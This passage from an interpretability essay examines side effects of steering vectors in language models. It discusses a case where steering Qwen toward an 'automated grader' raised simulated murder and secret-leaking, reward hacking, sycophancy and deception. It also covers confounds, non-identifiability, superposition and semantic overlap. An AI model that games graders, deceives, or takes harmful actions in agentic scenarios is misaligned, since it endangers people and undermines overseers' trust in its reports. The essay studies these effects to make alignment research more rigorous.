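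These results don't show that the drop is 60% artifact and 40% structure. The remaining 0.2 points could come from a confound that nobody has balanced, such as the software theme of the questions, or from the judge mistaking a deferential tone for doubt. The missing 0.3 points may still be related to the model's structure, since people who accept correction may often hedge, and the model may have learned that association. The auditor's best next step would be to rebuild the vector from questions that aren't about software, and then to prompt for corrigibility without mentioning doubt.

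### The automated-grading vector

The 2026 forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a real case with the same difficulties. The researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The vector was the difference in mean activations at the last token of the prompt, and they added it at layer 36.

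Steering toward the script made the model more likely to kill someone or leak company secrets in simulated scenarios. It also lowered TruthfulQA scores and made the model's answers to personality questions less agreeable and more manipulative. Steering toward the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effect. But steering toward the script slightly improved behavior in a blackmail scenario and reduced deception in a text adventure game, and steering toward the human evaluator increased sycophancy in early tests.

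None of the prompts mentioned violence, so the contrast data contained no obvious source for these changes. The researchers suspect that training with automatic grading gave the model a more ruthless persona for such tasks. But the vector might move the model toward the idea of an automated grader, away from the idea of a human reviewer, or toward the general idea of being graded.

To separate them, the researchers built two more vectors, each comparing prompts with one of the grading statements to the same prompts without it. These vectors had similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests that both mainly represent the presence of a grading statement. That feature appears on both sides of the original contrast data and should cancel out, so "being graded" is an unlikely cause.

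The researchers then steered with the vector for the human-grader statement. Steering toward the statement reduced harmful actions in the simulated scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase them. They concluded that the misbehavior comes mostly from moving toward an automated grader rather than away from a human.

The geometry weakens this conclusion. If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.8, each has an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the difference between them, which here is the original vector. Pushing away from the human-grader statement therefore moves the activation along the original vector only about a third as far as an equally long push with that vector would. The rest of the push mostly removes the idea that there is a grading statement. So the effect might be weak even if moving away from a human did matter. Steering with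 the vector for the automated-grader statement would be a more direct test, but the researchers don't report doing this.

A commenter on the post noticed another confound. In some pairs, the script checks whether an answer is correct, while the person rates how good it is, so the prompts differ in both grader and criterion. The commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of grader (machine or human) and criterion (correctness or quality), then computed one direction for each factor. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the grader direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction.

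The commenter removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each remainder separately. The table shows the results at strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, in that order. The reward-hacking gap measures how much the model prioritizes its score under the grading instructions over the general quality of its answer.

| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
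| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 | 87.0% → 82.3% |
| Grader only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 | 87.0% → 83.8% |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 | 84.8% → 84.2% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 | 84.1% → 85.1% |

The harmful actions change with the criterion, while reward hacking and the TruthfulQA scores change with the grader. The apparent shift toward a bad persona may therefore be two separate effects that the wording of the prompts combined.

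The evidence for this split is thin. The random vector changed the leaking rate by 16 points, as much as the original vector did, though in the other direction. At a strength of 0.3, the leaking rate differed by 46 points between the random vector's positive and negative signs, and the grader-only vector raised the murder rate from 32% to 74%, so the split no longer held. There was only one random vector, and the commenter described the work as rushed.

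The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with a direction from "ethical" to "ruthless" instructions. This is consistent with the harmful behavior coming from the model's response to the vector rather than from ruthless content in the prompts. But the answer-letter experiments showed that a small component can have a large effect. Another commenter suggested that the model might also have taken automatic grading as a sign that the scenarios were games without real consequences. The researchers say that preliminary tests with prompts suggest the same effect as steering, which is evidence against a pure steering artifact. But all the results come from one model, and the researchers say they aren't sure how to interpret them.

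### Different vectors, same measured behavior

The grading case shows how hard it is to infer a vector's contents from a change in behavior. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that this problem has no unique solution. A quantity is non-identifiable if different values would produce the same observations.

Their proof starts from a linear approximation. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is about αJv, where the matrix J says how much each score responds to each number in the activation. If a vector n has no effect on the scores, then Jn = 0 and

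J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

If later layers ignore n on every prompt, adding any multiple of n to v leaves the output unchanged, and no test of the output could show which vector the experimenter used. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so later layers may ignore n on one prompt and not on another.

In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors made little difference to automatic scores for traits such as politeness. Difference-in-means vectors and principal components also gave similar scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But the published comparisons are only between steered versions of the model, so two vectors that barely change a trait would also give similar scores. This may be why two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions seemed equivalent for sentiment.

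In Qwen, steering toward formality changed the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. In Qwen, the change from the perpendicular addition was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from the replacement. But simple geometry predicts a ratio of about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, because the addition moves the activation by the steering vector's length and the replacement moves it by about √2 times that length. The Qwen results therefore give no sign that later layers ignore the perpendicular vectors. In Llama, the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so its later layers may partly ignore them.

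If two vectors produce the same output on every prompt, they also have the same effect on behavior B, so strict non-identifiability wouldn't matter for spillover. The practical problem arises when two vectors match only on the behavior that the experimenter measured.

Suppose behavior A depends on the sum of two internal features, x and y, while behavior B depends only on y. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise A by the same amount, but only (0, 1) changes B. An experimenter who found (0, 1) might conclude that the model links A and B, and one who found (1, 0) might conclude that it doesn't. Their observations would be correct for the vector each tested, but one vector isn't enough to support either conclusion about the model. This is one reason to build several vectors for A, preferably by different methods, and to report how many of them change B.

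### Superposition as a possible cause

A model can also tie two behaviors together without having learned any connection between them. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

A push of 1 along the first feature's direction then moves the activation by −0.5 along each of the others. This causes little trouble in ordinary use if the features are rarely active at the same time. But a steering vector acts on every token, whether or not its feature would normally be active there, so the overlap could appear as spillover.

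Superposition is one hypothesis for spillover, but the
overlap between unrelated directions may be too small to explain it. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. One accidental overlap that small would have almost no effect, though many together might. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that steering can damage behavior it was meant to preserve even when researchers have correctly located the concept. Superposition would produce this result, but so would a learned link or general damage.

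Separately trained models could share the same overlaps between features, because superposition could preserve patterns from the training text. In small networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that features that often occur together end up at right angles if there are enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions they lie close together, and with fewer still they merge into one. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposing directions. If the overlaps were instead accidental, equally clean vectors should produce different spillover in two separately trained models.

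### When a confound is also a real correlation

A steering vector's side effect may reflect both a dataset artifact and the model's structure. Contrast examples usually come from people or from language models trained on human text, and the target model learned from similar text. If people who accept correction also tend to hedge, hedging will be more common among the corrigible examples, and the model may have learned to connect the two. The imbalance would then confound the vector, but it would also hint that the model links corrigibility with hedging.

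Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found overlaps of this kind in the vectors that models use for individual words. They computed directions for 28 contrasts, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, and compared them with how people in the United States rated 301 words. Two directions overlapped more when people's ratings on those contrasts were more strongly correlated, and the correlation between these two measures was 0.76 in Gemma-3-12B.

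They then shifted a word's vector along the direction for one contrast and asked the model about the word on another contrast. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. This side effect grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that reduces these overlaps, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%, so the overlaps seem to carry some of the words' meaning.

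This experiment changed single words at the model's input, before the later layers had processed them. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity in the middle of a model predicted little of the spillover between behaviors. The word experiment therefore shows that associations from human language can cause side effects, but it doesn't show how much of the spillover from ordinary steering vectors they explain.

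Both explanations can be true at once, so balancing the data may not remove the side effect. In the invented audit, balanced examples give a vector that contains less hedging, but the model may still hedge more whenever it becomes more corrigible. The auditor can test this by prompting the model to accept corrections, without asking it to express doubt, and counting the hedges. If hedges become more common, the model probably links the two behaviors already, and the unbalanced examples added to that link. If they don't, the link more likely came from the examples.
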